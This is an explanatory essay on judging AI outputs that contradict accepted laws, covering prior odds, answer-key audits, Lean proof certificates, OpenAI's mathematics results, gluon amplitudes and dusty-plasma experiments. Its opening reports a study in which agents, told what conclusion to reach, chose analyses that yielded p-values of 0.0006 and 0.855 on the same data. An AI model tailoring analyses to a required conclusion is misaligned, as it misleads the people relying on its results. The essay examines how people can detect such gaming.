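An agent can easily produce a p-value that fits the conclusion it was told to reach. Researchers gave two agents the same American health survey and let both make any analytic choices that an epidemiologist could defend. One was told to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and it got a p-value of 0.0006. The other was told to find no connection and got 0.855. POPPER's formula converts 0.0006 to an e-value of 20.4, enough to pass a 5% threshold in one step. But the formula is valid only if someone chose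 the analysis before looking at the results.

Honest agents can get the p-value wrong too. In experiments covered in *Fisher-R1* (2026), agents made subtle inference errors even when the hypothesis and data were well defined. Outsiders often can't check the p-value either, because without logs they can't tell whether a reported test was the only one run or the best of fifty. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run.

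POPPER also tests one hypothesis at a time. A system that proposes hundreds of violations needs a limit on the share of accepted violations that are false, and *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) uses e-values to control that share.

### Where the starting odds could come from

The figure of 1 to 10,000 was invented, and everything above depends on it. Part of it can be estimated. Let $f$ be the share of cases in which the law fails, although people think it applies. Let $c$ be the chance that the AI system gets such a case right, and $m$ the chance that it breaks the law by mistake when the law holds. When the system produces a violation, the odds that the violation is correct are

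$$\frac{f\,c}{(1-f)\,m}.$$

A more reliable system needs less evidence to overrule the same law. If the law fails in one case out of 100,000, and the system always detects the failure but also wrongly breaks the law one time in ten when it holds, the odds that a reported violation is real are about 1 to 10,000. If the system wrongly breaks the law only one time in a thousand, the odds are about 1 to 100, and passing two independent tests that each favor the violation 20 to 1 is enough to make it more likely right than wrong.

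Supervisors can measure $m$ by giving the system many cases where nobody doubts the law, much as Fluri and colleagues did with equivalent chess positions. Supervisors can set $c$ to 1, which gives the claim the benefit of the doubt.

$f$ is hard to estimate because a case in which the law fails looks like any other until someone discovers the failure. The law's track record is a rough substitute for the whole calculation. If people have tested 50 earlier claims that a law fails and all 50 were wrong, a simple rule due to Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance that the next one is right at 1 in 52. Hardly any law has faced 10,000 serious challenges, so a track record alone can rarely justify odds as low as 1 to 10,000. Justifying such odds also requires asking what else would have to be false if the law failed. If energy were not conserved, a great deal of successful physics would need another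 explanation, whereas the rule about the beads could fail without casting doubt on anything else.

Careful people will still disagree about $f$ by a factor of ten or more. They can at least write down their odds before the test and publish the likelihood ratio afterward, so that readers can apply it to their own odds. The system's stated confidence should not be used as the starting odds, because it was least reliable for novel laws in the backtest of AI-proposed laws.

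### Wrong answer keys

Measuring how often a system is wrong requires knowing the right answers, and published answers are less dependable than people assumed. Ansari and colleagues took 502 questions from four physics benchmarks and selected the 250 on which the benchmarks' own graders had rejected GPT-5.6-Sol's answers. Physics PhD students then reviewed each rejection.

| Reason for the rejection | Number | Share |
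|---|---|---|
| The question or the official answer was defective | 143 | 57.2% |
| The model's answer was right and the grader failed to recognise it | 95 | 38.0% |
| The model made an error in physics | 12 | 4.8% |

In one case the grader gave no credit for $P/(3\sqrt6)$ because the official answer was $\sqrt6\,P/18$, which is the same number.

The reviewers put every defective question in the first row, whatever the model had answered, so the 12 errors are not a count of all the model's wrong answers. Two people reviewed 196 of the cases, and a third reviewed the 56 on which they disagreed. The reviewers also saw a preliminary review written by an AI, which may have influenced them. Even so, these figures do not support the conclusion that most of the 250 rejections were the model's fault.

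Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) had a similar experience in *TheoPhysEval* with 50 unpublished research problems. They marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, then found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected them, the model scored 49 out of 50.

These studies don't support the conclusion that a strong model is usually right when it contradicts accepted physics, because they found errors in official answers and overturned no laws. An official answer is usually one person's calculation for one question, and few people may ever have checked it, whereas a well-established law has survived many tests, some by people who would have become famous by breaking it. The reviewers also used accepted physics to decide that the official answers were wrong.

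In one of the audited questions the law was on the model's side. The question asked for the value of

$$\frac{1 - \cos\theta_{14}}{1 - \cos\theta_{34}},$$

where the angles are those between pairs of stars. A cosine is never greater than 1, so the ratio cannot be negative. The official answer was $-\sqrt2$. The model gave $2 - \sqrt2$, which is correct. A program that enforced this simple rule would have rejected the answer key.

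The audit does affect the odds in another way. Software that reports a broken law has compared the output with somebody's written version of that law, which can contain the same kinds of errors as an answer key. Researchers should check the equation in the software before they calculate the odds that the law of gravity is wrong, because a network that tracked the pillow perfectly would have violated the misprinted equation.

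## When is a claim easier to check than to produce?

Asking for a checkable consequence only helps if people can do the check. When an AI system is more capable than they are, the check has to be easier than the discovery was, and sometimes it is much easier. For example, finding the prime factors of 8,633 by dividing by 2, 3, 5 and so on means trying 23 primes that fail before reaching 89. Checking the answer, 89 × 97, takes one multiplication. The gap widens quickly as the numbers grow. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, points out that a computer can check the factors of a product of two 1,000-digit primes in a split second, while finding them is practically impossible. For problems like this, an AI system can be quite unreliable and still useful, because users can detect a wrong answer with one multiplication.

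### Certificates

Computer scientists call a piece of evidence like 89 × 97 a *certificate*, and they use the idea to define a class of problems called NP. A type of yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. More exactly, there has to be a checking program $V$ and a polynomial $p$ such that, for every question $x$ of that type,

$$\text{the answer to } x \text{ is yes} \iff V(x, w) = 1 \text{ for some } w \text{ with } |w| \le p(|x|).$$

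Here $w$ is the certificate, $|x|$ and $|w|$ are lengths, and the running time of $V$ grows at most polynomially in $|x|$. One question of this type is whether a number $N$ has a factor between 2 and $k$, where the factor is the certificate. The definition does not require a way to find $w$, and most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP have no quick way to find it.

The definition also covers only the answer "yes". A completed sudoku grid shows that a puzzle has a solution, but it is much less clear what could show that a puzzle has none. For sudokus of unlimited size, most computer scientists believe that no kind of certificate for a "no" answer is always short. Factoring is unusual because "no" answers also have short certificates. To show that 8,633 has no factor between 2 and 50, one can give its two prime factors and check that both are prime.

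It is easier to argue against a law than for one. A single verified exception shows that the law doesn't always hold, while showing that it has no exceptions would mean ruling them out in every case the law covers.

### Flaws that nobody looked for

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) lists five things that make a task easy to verify. People agree on what a good solution is, they can check one in seconds, they can check many at once, the result of the check closely matches the solution's quality, and the check ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them. One of Wei's examples is a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, but anyone can quickly see whether it works.

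But a visitor cannot see whether the site's code lets strangers read private messages. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that checking is not easier than producing in general, and that people think it is because they have NP problems in mind. In one of his examples, a buyer wants to know that a large piece of code from a contractor does its job and has no security holes. Software tools can in principle prove both, but the buyer first has to write down exactly what the code should do, which is often as much work as writing the code. The contractor can also stick to techniques they understand, while the buyer has to check whatever the contractor used.

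Wentworth's most extreme example is a program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide for every program whether it will stop.

Other researchers replied that supervisors do not need such a method, because they only have to judge the program in front of them. If they cannot tell whether it stops, they can reject it and ask for another. Similarly, it might take precise instruments and some philosophy to decide whether a pile of sand 6.0000001 inches high is more than six inches tall, but a supervisor can ask for a taller pile. Critics also doubted that hidden flaws in everyday things like keyboards matter much, unless building a better keyboard is easier than noticing what is wrong with the old one.

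In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike suggests having a second AI model help the checker. People are bad at finding bugs in code, but they can tell much more easily whether a possible bug the model points out is real. This works well for the bugs the model reports. If it reports none, the supervisor again has to check a claim that something does not exist, in this case a bug.

The rule for outputs that break a domain law follows the critics' advice, since it lets supervisors reject anything they cannot check. Wentworth's argument still applies to whatever the check does not cover. Filming the beads at 44 cm could support a new force law for that apparatus, but it would not show that a machine designed using that law is safe.

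### What a proof checker guarantees

A proof can serve as a certificate even for a claim about infinitely many cases. Ordinary proofs are written in prose, and a referee may spend months checking one. In a *formal proof*, the author spells out every step in a language that a computer can check, such as Lean. A small program called the *kernel* checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how many failed attempts came before it.

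Lean certificates greatly reduce what people have to read to check a proof. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten new results by an AI model. People used the same model to turn its arguments into papers. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model then wrote a Lean certificate for each result. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that a reader can check twelve formal statements and their axioms instead of 249 pages.

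Lean's kernel cannot check that a formal statement means what its author intended. Lean defines 1/0 as 0, and for natural numbers it defines 3 − 5 as 0, so that every expression has a value. A formula copied from a textbook can therefore mean something different in Lean.

Sometimes the difference between a formal statement and the original is harmless. *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)* (Harvey and van der Hoeven, 2021) proves how quickly a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes on tapes, can multiply integers. In the formal version in Lean, the machine has stacks, where it can add or remove symbols only at the top. Two stacks can replace a tape, because one can hold everything to the left of the machine's current position and the other everything to the right. The two statements are therefore equivalent, but a reader has to know about Turing machines to see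 that.

People also have to check which axioms a proof depends on. Lean can list them all, and ordinary mathematics needs only three standard ones. An extra axiom might be false or might simply restate the theorem. The list also shows whether the proof relies on Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

These checks fell behind after OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems on 6 October 2026. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate, but that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) gives a lower count, 127 of the 372. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. According to Zvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, the three withdrawn papers came from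 a group without Lean proofs. That is what one would expect if the certificates work, though three is a small number.

### The fastest way to multiply

One of the October results broke a limit that most experts believed in. Multiplying two $n$-digit numbers by the school method takes about $n^2$ steps, because every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other. Scientific American's *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers* reports that mathematicians thought for millennia that this was the fastest way, until a 23-year-old student found a faster one in 1960.

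The student was Anatoly Karatsuba. Split each number into two halves, so that one is $aB + b$ and the other is $cB + d$, where $B$ is a power of ten. Then

$$(aB + b)(cB + d) = ac\,B^2 + (ad + bc)\,B + bd.$$

This seems to need four smaller multiplications, but

$$ad + bc = (a+b)(c+d) - ac - bd,$$

so three are enough. For 12 × 34, the three products are 1 × 3 = 3, 2 × 4 = 8 and 3 × 7 = 21. The middle term is 21 − 3 − 8 = 10, and the answer is 300 + 100 + 8 = 408. If one applies the same trick to the halves, and to their halves, doubling the length of the numbers triples the work instead of quadrupling it. Anyone who knows school algebra can check this in a minute, although nobody had found it in thousands of years.

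In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen came close to $n \log n$ steps and conjectured that $n \log n$ was possible. Harvey and van der Hoeven proved them right fifty years later, and most experts thought nobody could do better. The algorithm OpenAI published in October 2026 takes about $n(\log n)^{1-\kappa}$ steps, where $\kappa$ is a small positive constant. The table ignores constant factors, takes logarithms to base 2, and sets $\kappa$ at 0.003, close to the value later contributors have used.

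| Year | Steps for $n$-bit numbers | Steps for numbers of about a million bits |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1960 | $n^2$ | 1.1 trillion |
| 1960 | $n^{1.585}$ | 3.5 billion |
| 1971 | $n \log n \log\log n$ | 91 million |
| 2021 | $n \log n$ | 21.0 million |
| 2026 | $n(\log n)^{1-\kappa}$ | 20.8 million |

The latest saving is less than 1%, and the constant factors that the table leaves out could easily be larger. For the saving to reach one half, $n$ itself would need more than $10^{99}$ digits. No computer could ever store such numbers, so nobody can test the claim by timing their multiplication.

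A proof can settle a claim without a novel prediction. The rule requires a prediction because a few tested cases have to stand in for all the others, but a proof covers every case. A proof also removes the usual worries about accommodation, or fitting a claim to results already known. OpenAI's model may have tried thousands of approaches, and its training data certainly contained earlier work on multiplication, but neither affects whether the steps of the proof are valid.

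The claim disproved in October, that multiplication needs $n \log n$ steps, was only a conjecture. People believed it because many good mathematicians had failed to do better. Before 1960, the same kind of evidence had supported a limit of $n^2$ for much longer. A supervisor who had listed the $n \log n$ limit as a logical truth would have rejected a correct algorithm. If someone had proved the limit, the rejection would have been right, provided that this proof and the proof of the algorithm's running time counted steps in the same way.

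Mathematicians can also build on a new result without first deciding whether to trust it. *Improved Exact and Approximate Quantum Fourier Transforms from Multiplication* (Kayal, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a circuit can multiply $n$-bit numbers with about $n(\log n)^\alpha$ gates, then a quantum computer can perform an important operation on $q$ quantum bits with about $q(\log q)^\alpha$ gates. The theorem would still hold if OpenAI's proof were wrong, because it assumes the multiplication speed. With Harvey and van der Hoeven's algorithm, $\alpha$ is 1, and with OpenAI's it is $1 - \kappa$.

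### The Fourier transform and its new limit

The discrete Fourier transform takes $n$ numbers, such as samples of a sound, and calculates how strongly each of $n$ frequencies is present. Each result is a weighted sum of all the inputs,

$$X_j = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} e^{2\pi i jk/n}\, x_k,$$

so calculating them one by one takes about $n^2$ steps. A method from 1965, the fast Fourier transform, takes about $n \log n$. In autumn 2026 OpenAI published a slightly faster one, and other people began to improve on it.

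Yao and Liu (2026), in *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound*, reduced the number of steps to about $n(\log n)^{1-\delta}$ with $\delta = 0.0030201659$. Their algorithm assembles target jobs from smaller blocks of computation. A block or job that acts on $r$ coordinates has weight $r^t$, where $t$ is just below 1, and the method saves work only if the blocks weigh less in total than the jobs. On a convenient scale, Yao and Liu proved that the blocks weigh at most 1661.483013014771 and the jobs at least 1661.483013061537. These bounds agree in their first eleven digits, so a referee could easily make a mistake comparing them. Yao and Liu therefore used exact fractions and confirmed the inequalities with a separate program.

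Lean also checked the whole theorem. Software compared the formal statement with a reference version of the problem, the kernel rechecked the proof, and the list of axioms contained only the three standard ones. A reader still has to notice that the theorem counts operations on exact complex numbers of unlimited size, whereas a real computer rounds them.

On 24 November OpenAI published a much larger improvement. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* describes the paper as giving both a faster method and a limit on how fast any circuit can be. Andreas Maier reported in December that the number of operations is about $n\sqrt{\log n}$ and that the result has a Lean proof. This holds for linear circuits, in which each step multiplies two earlier values by fixed numbers and adds the results. For a million inputs, the factor $\sqrt{\log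 n}$ is about 4.5, compared with a factor of 20 for the old method.

The limit is a claim that no faster linear circuit exists, even among those nobody has thought of. Decades of failure to find one could only have made the limit plausible. The proof makes it a logical truth, so a supervisor can reject any AI output that claims to beat it with a linear circuit. A different kind of method might still be faster.

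OpenAI's other paper of that day proves that multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices (square grids of numbers) takes at least $n^{9/4}/2$ multiplications and divisions. Many researchers had hoped to get the exponent down to 2, and Kasanmascheff notes that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims this is possible. OpenAI's Lean proof is a strong reason to think Sun is wrong, but someone still has to compare what each of them means by a calculation. The paper allows division, but the Lean proof covers only calculations without it, as *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) points out. This gap matters little for the real and complex numbers, because Strassen showed in 1973 that division does not help with this kind of problem. A reader would need to know of Strassen's theorem to judge how much the gap matters.

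### From mathematics to nature

The formula $n^2 + n + 41$ gives a prime number for every integer $n$ from 0 to 39. If someone proposed as a law that it always gives a prime, forty predictions in a row would succeed. The prediction for $n = 40$ would fail, because $40^2 + 40 + 41 = 1681$, which is 41 × 41.

In mathematics a proof can rule out such a surprise. A law of nature can't be proved this way, because there are no axioms about nature to take as given. Lean could verify that an exponent of 2.3 makes a bead's nearest point advance by about 70° per orbit, because that is mathematics, but checking that the exponent is actually 2.3 requires measurements. These can support the exponent but not prove it, since another law may give the same results.

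Scientific claims also usually come as prose, which takes a lot of work to check. Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* that authors start with something like a network of claims, evidence and assumptions, and flatten it into a text that reads well. Each reader who wants to check the paper has to rebuild the network by finding the evidence for each claim and working out which assumptions were left unstated. When plausible papers took months to write, the effort kept many bad ones from appearing. AI has removed much of that effort without making checking comparably easier.

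The evidence Ma cites suggests that AI reviewers cannot yet close the gap between producing papers and checking them. In recent benchmarks, automated systems missed far too many significant errors in scientific manuscripts to be useful as a filter, and they did poorly at judging whether social science results were reproducible. These systems may improve quickly, but Ma expects the imbalance to remain because a better generator lets one person produce many more papers, and somebody still has to run the checker on each one, however good it is.

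Even in a mathematical paper, an important result can be hard to spot in the prose. OpenAI's matrix proof relies on a lower bound for a simpler problem, deciding whether a list contains any item twice. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that this bound may settle a question open since the early 1970s, and that OpenAI had not announced it. Two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed it while reading the paper, which Zamir found long and difficult to follow. The Lean proof does not fully cover the bound.

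Ma proposes that authors publish a *blueprint* with each paper, a diagram showing which evidence and assumptions support which claims, so that people can check one link at a time. The blueprint exists only as a prototype, and making one takes expert work. It can show where an argument needs checking but cannot prove that the argument is right.

A registered prediction removes some of the work of checking a claim. The laboratory that films the beads at 44 cm can measure the ratio without following the reasoning behind the predicted value of 9.85. But someone who understands the argument still has to choose what to measure.

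## How were real AI results that broke accepted rules checked?

In February 2026, physicists working with OpenAI's models published a formula for a particle process that many of their colleagues thought could not happen. In 2025, physicists at Emory University used neural networks to study charged dust and found that two common assumptions about it did not hold. The first group had a proof of its formula, while the Emory group relied mostly on showing that separate parts of its analysis agreed. Neither result rests on a prediction that another laboratory tested.

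### Why physicists expected zero

Physicists use a number called the *scattering amplitude* to calculate how likely each outcome of a gluon collision is. Every gluon has a *helicity*, plus or minus, depending on which way it spins relative to its motion. When exactly one gluon had minus helicity, physicists usually took the amplitude to be zero at *tree level*, a first approximation that leaves out diagrams with closed loops. The only exception they recognised was a collision of three gluons.

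Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) recount the argument behind this rule in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*. Each of the $n$ gluons contributes a polarisation vector, which describes how its field oscillates. The amplitude is a single number, so the calculation has to multiply each polarisation vector by either another polarisation vector or a momentum. Physicists can choose part of each polarisation vector freely without affecting the result, and with only one minus gluon they can make all of them perpendicular. The product of any two is then zero, so a term can be nonzero only if it multiplies each of the $n$ vectors by a momentum. But a tree diagram supplies at most $n-2$ momenta, so every term multiplies at least two polarisation vectors together and is therefore zero.

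The loophole is that the convenient choice can involve dividing by zero. The momentum of a massless particle $i$ splits into two pairs of numbers, $\lambda_i$ and $\tilde\lambda_i$. The quantity $\langle ij\rangle$ is zero if $\lambda_i$ and $\lambda_j$ are parallel, $[ij]$ is zero if $\tilde\lambda_i$ and $\tilde\lambda_j$ are, and

$$(p_i + p_j)^2 = \langle ij\rangle\,[ij].$$

If gluon 1 is the one with negative helicity, choosing polarisation vectors that are all perpendicular to each other puts $\langle 1a\rangle$ in the denominator of the vector for every other gluon $a$. That choice is impossible if $\langle 1a\rangle = 0$. Guevara and colleagues therefore looked at *half-collinear* momenta, for which every $\langle ij\rangle$ is zero but the $[ij]$ can be nonzero.

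Real gluons cannot have such momenta. In ordinary spacetime $\langle ij\rangle$ and $[ij]$ always have the same size, so one cannot vanish without the other. The half-collinear case requires either complex momenta or a hypothetical spacetime with two time and two space dimensions. Physicists use both as mathematical tools. No accelerator could test the formula, so every check had to be mathematical.

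A gap in the argument for zero does not show that the amplitude is anything else. Brandhuber, Pichini and colleagues (2026), in *N=4 single-minus superamplitudes and dual superconformal symmetry*, explain where the nonzero part comes from. Feynman's rules contain fractions such as $1/s$, where $s$ can be zero. The complete rule adds a tiny imaginary number $i\varepsilon$ to the denominator, which gives

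$$\frac{1}{s + i\varepsilon} = \mathrm{PV}\,\frac{1}{s} - i\pi\,\delta(s).$$

The first term is the ordinary fraction, and the second is an infinitely narrow spike at $s = 0$. Physicists usually work with momenta for which $s$ isn't zero, so they leave out the spike. When only one gluon is minus, the ordinary terms cancel and only the spikes remain.

### What the physicists did and what the models did

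Harvard University's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that three of the physicists, Alfredo Guevara, David Skinner and Andrew Strominger, doubted the rule before the new models were involved. The rule was already puzzling because, in a simplified version of the theory, the classical equations have a rich set of solutions. Tree amplitudes should contain the same information, but it is hard to see how they could if nearly all of them are zero.

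The physicists worked out the amplitudes for up to six gluons by hand. The expression for six had 32 terms, and they could not find a simple pattern. An earlier version of ChatGPT had not helped either.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro, a publicly available model, simplified the expressions for a special region in which one gluon comes in and the others go out. It then proposed a formula for any number of gluons. An internal OpenAI model worked on the problem for about 12 hours, arrived at the same formula and proved it. The physicists spent a week analyzing the solution, checking it by hand and writing the paper.

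People suspected that the rule had an exception and calculated the first examples, and the models then found the general formula. Alex Lupsasca, a co-author employed by OpenAI, called the result "the first significant discovery in theoretical physics that is done by an AI". That may be a fair description of the formula, but the AI did not discover the exception. The formula was much easier to trust because the physicists could compare it with four-, five- and six-gluon results that no model had produced.

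### Checking the formula

The formula gives the part of the amplitude that remains after one removes the spikes and some standard factors:

$$A_{1\cdots n} = \frac{1}{2^{\,n-2}} \prod_{m=2}^{n-1} \left(\mathrm{sg}_{m,m+1} + \mathrm{sg}_{1,2\cdots m}\right).$$

Here $\mathrm{sg}_{ij}$ is the sign of $[ij]$, either 1 or −1. For $\mathrm{sg}_{1,2\cdots m}$, one first adds up the $\tilde\lambda$s of gluons 2 to $m$. Each factor, once halved, is −1, 0 or 1, so the whole product is too. For four gluons the formula becomes

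$$A_{1234} = \tfrac14\,(\mathrm{sg}_{12} + \mathrm{sg}_{23})(\mathrm{sg}_{34} + \mathrm{sg}_{41}).$$

Anyone can try this with small numbers. Let $\tilde\lambda_2 = (1, 0)$, $\tilde\lambda_3 = (1, 1)$ and $\tilde\lambda_4 = (1, 3)$. The four must sum to zero, so $\tilde\lambda_1 = (-3, -4)$. The bracket of two pairs $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$ is $bc - ad$, which gives $[12] = -4$, $[23] = -1$, $[34] = -2$ and $[41] = -5$. All four are negative, so $A_{1234} = \tfrac14(-2)(-2) = 1$.

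One of the checks concerns the order of the gluons. If gluon 1 were a photon-like particle, it would not interact with the others, and the amplitudes for all its possible positions among them would have to cancel. For four gluons this means

$$A_{1234} + A_{1342} + A_{1423} = 0.$$

With the same numbers, the second amplitude is −1 and the third is 0, so the sum is 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, as required. Physicists call this condition *U(1) decoupling*. It is one of five main checks that Guevara and colleagues report.

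| Check | What it requires | Would an amplitude of zero pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Berends–Giele recursion | The amplitude agrees with a step-by-step calculation equivalent to adding up all the Feynman diagrams | No |
| Weinberg's soft theorem | As one gluon's energy falls to zero, the amplitude becomes a known factor times the amplitude without that gluon | No |
| Cyclicity | Moving the first gluon to the end of the order changes nothing | Yes |
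| U(1) decoupling | The amplitudes for all positions of one gluon cancel | Yes |
| Kleiss–Kuijf relations | Amplitudes for certain other sets of orders are related in a fixed way | Yes |

Only the first two checks distinguish the new claim from the old rule. An amplitude that is zero for four or more gluons trivially passes the last three. It fails the soft theorem because the three-gluon amplitude is nonzero, and the theorem then implies that some four-gluon amplitudes are nonzero too.

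Cyclicity is a weaker test than the recursion because Guevara and colleagues assumed it to extend the formula from the region where gluon 1 is incoming to the regions for the other gluons. The recursion is the decisive check because it follows from the theory itself, and the proof shows that the formula satisfies it for every number of gluons.

Another standard method, BCFW recursion, would have missed the result. Many physicists use it to calculate tree amplitudes, but Brandhuber and colleagues point out that it ignores the $i\varepsilon$ and so cannot produce the spikes. A supervisor who relied on it would have found no amplitude and might have rejected a correct formula. Although BCFW recursion and the argument for zero use different mathematics, neither covers half-collinear momenta, so their agreement would have been no evidence about that case.

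### A narrower rule

In March 2026 the same five people published a version for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero*, use the same loophole and derive their main formula in two ways. One derivation assumes that a known symmetry of gravity applies to these amplitudes and that they vary smoothly within a certain region. The other uses a recursion equivalent to adding up Feynman diagrams and needs neither assumption. For five gravitons, an expression with 44 terms shrinks in that region to

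$$([21] + [31] + [41])\,([32] + [42])\,[43].$$

The models did more of the work on the graviton result than on the earlier gluon result. According to OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro received the gluon paper, constructed the graviton amplitudes and drafted a preliminary paper. OpenAI announced the graviton result 19 days after the gluon one, and much of that time went into confirming derivations and writing them up. Checking and writing had become the slow part, whereas physicists had taken much longer to find the gluon result than to check it.

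Brandhuber and colleagues at Queen Mary University of London provided a test from outside the original team. They extended the published gluon amplitudes to a theory with more symmetry between particles and proved that the result respects a hidden symmetry of that theory. The usual proof of this symmetry relies on BCFW recursion, so it did not cover the new amplitudes. An incorrect formula would probably have broken the symmetry, but the group did not rederive the amplitudes themselves. They did most of the calculations with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and physicists confirmed all of them.

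Physicists kept the old rule. Noah Miller's August 2026 review, *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory*, still stated that these tree amplitudes vanish except for three particles, and gave the half-collinear exception in a footnote. Miller knew the new work well and was writing a related paper with Guevara. A footnote seems the right place for the exception, because the amplitude is still zero for any momenta that real gluons can have.

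This case would have been fairly easy under the proposal. Its first condition is to state the law and its regime precisely, and doing so removes the conflict. The argument for zero is a theorem about momenta that are not half-collinear, but people had stopped mentioning that restriction. A supervisor classifying domain laws might have listed the rule as a logical truth and rejected the formula, even though the rule is a logical truth only with the restriction included.

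### Charged dust in a plasma

The Emory case is harder to check because it concerns nature, where claims can't be proved. A *dusty plasma* is an ionised gas containing small solid particles. Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues put plastic spheres about a hundredth of a millimetre wide into thin argon gas above a flat electrode (*Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas*, 2025). Each sphere picked up roughly 10,000 electrons, and the electrode's repulsion held it about 4 mm up. A magnet inside the electrode made the ions in the gas swirl, which kept the spheres moving. A sheet of laser light swept through the spheres 200 times a second while a high-speed camera recorded their positions in three dimensions. The researchers ran the experiment five times, with between 9 and 18 spheres.

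They then trained three neural networks together to explain the horizontal motion:

| Network | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | The horizontal distance between two spheres, their heights and their size labels | The force of one sphere on the other |
| Surroundings | One sphere's position and size label | The force from electric fields and flowing ions |
| Drag | One sphere's size label | How strongly the gas slows it |

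The size label was a sphere's average height, since heavier spheres float lower. All the outputs are per unit of mass, so they add up to an acceleration:

$$\ddot{\boldsymbol\rho}_i = \sum_{j \neq i} f_{ij}\,\hat{\boldsymbol\rho}_{ij} + \mathbf{f}^{\,\text{env}}_i - \gamma_i\,\dot{\boldsymbol\rho}_i.$$

Here $\boldsymbol\rho_i$ is the horizontal position of sphere $i$, dots mark rates of change, and $\hat{\boldsymbol\rho}_{ij}$ points from sphere $j$ to sphere $i$.

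The equation has several laws built in, so the networks could not break them whatever the data showed. It assumes that acceleration is force divided by mass and that drag is proportional to speed. It also assumes that spheres act on each other in pairs, along the horizontal line between them, and that the force between two spheres does not depend on where in the horizontal plane the pair is. If one of these laws were false, the networks would have fitted the data less well or assigned the discrepancy to the wrong force.

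Yu and colleagues did not require two spheres to push each other equally hard. When one sphere was higher than the other, the forces differed by a factor of up to about two at close range. The forces appear to violate Newton's third law because the equation leaves out the ions streaming down past each sphere. These ions gather below the sphere in a positively charged wake, which attracts spheres underneath. Physicists had already predicted and measured this effect.

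### Two estimates of each sphere's mass

To test the networks, the researchers divided each recording into ten consecutive parts, trained on nine and predicted the accelerations in the tenth, then repeated this for every part. The standard score, $R^2$, is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. It was above 0.99 in all five experiments.

A high score only shows that the three forces add up to the right total. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the networks could have made one force too large and another too small, so they estimated the mass of every sphere in two ways.

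The first estimate used the interaction network. Two spheres at the same height push each other equally hard, so the lighter one accelerates more, and the ratio of their accelerations gives the ratio of their masses. In one pair it was 2.6. The second estimate used the drag network. Under a law that Paul Epstein published in 1924, the drag coefficient for these spheres in argon is

$$\gamma = \frac{12.2\,P}{d},$$

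where $P$ is the gas pressure in pascals, $d$ is the diameter in micrometres and $\gamma$ is per second. The diameter and the density of the plastic then give the mass.

The two estimates agreed well. The test is demanding because mass grows as the cube of the diameter, so a 5% error in the drag would change the mass by about 15%. But the estimates were not completely independent. Both came from the same recordings, and the first gives only ratios, because dividing every mass by four and every charge by two would leave the fit unchanged. The researchers fixed the scale by setting the average mass of the largest spheres to the manufacturer's value, 1.65 nanograms.

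### Which assumptions the dust broke

In the simplest theory, all the spheres at one place in a plasma charge up to the same voltage. At a fixed voltage, a sphere's charge is proportional to its diameter $d$, and its mass $m$ is proportional to $d^3$, so its charge should be proportional to $m^{1/3}$. Yu and colleagues found exponents from 0.30 to 0.80, rising with gas pressure. The largest spheres they used were 1.6 times as wide as the smallest, so they would have 1.6 times the charge according to the theory, but 3.1 times with an exponent of 0.80.

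They also examined the *screening length*, the distance over which the surrounding plasma hides a charge. In the usual formula, the force between two spheres a distance $\rho$ apart is

$$F = \frac{A}{\rho}\left(\frac{1}{\rho} + \frac{1}{\lambda}\right)e^{-\rho/\lambda},$$

where $A$ depends on the charges and $\lambda$ is the screening length. Physicists commonly assume that $\lambda$ depends only on the plasma, but it increased with the size of the spheres, and was almost three times as long for one pair of large spheres as for a pair of small ones. This was less of a surprise, since an earlier experiment with vibrating particles had found the same trend. The formula also ignores the wakes and did not fit the forces exactly, so $\lambda$ partly reflects the wakes.

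The best check was a simulation in which the old assumptions were true. The researchers gave simulated spheres charges proportional to $m^{1/3}$ and one screening length for all sizes, then ran the same analysis. It recovered the charges and masses accurately, which suggests that the method does not create false exponents. But when the simulation included wakes, the analysis underestimated the screening length by 35%. The screening lengths inferred from the real data may have a similar bias.

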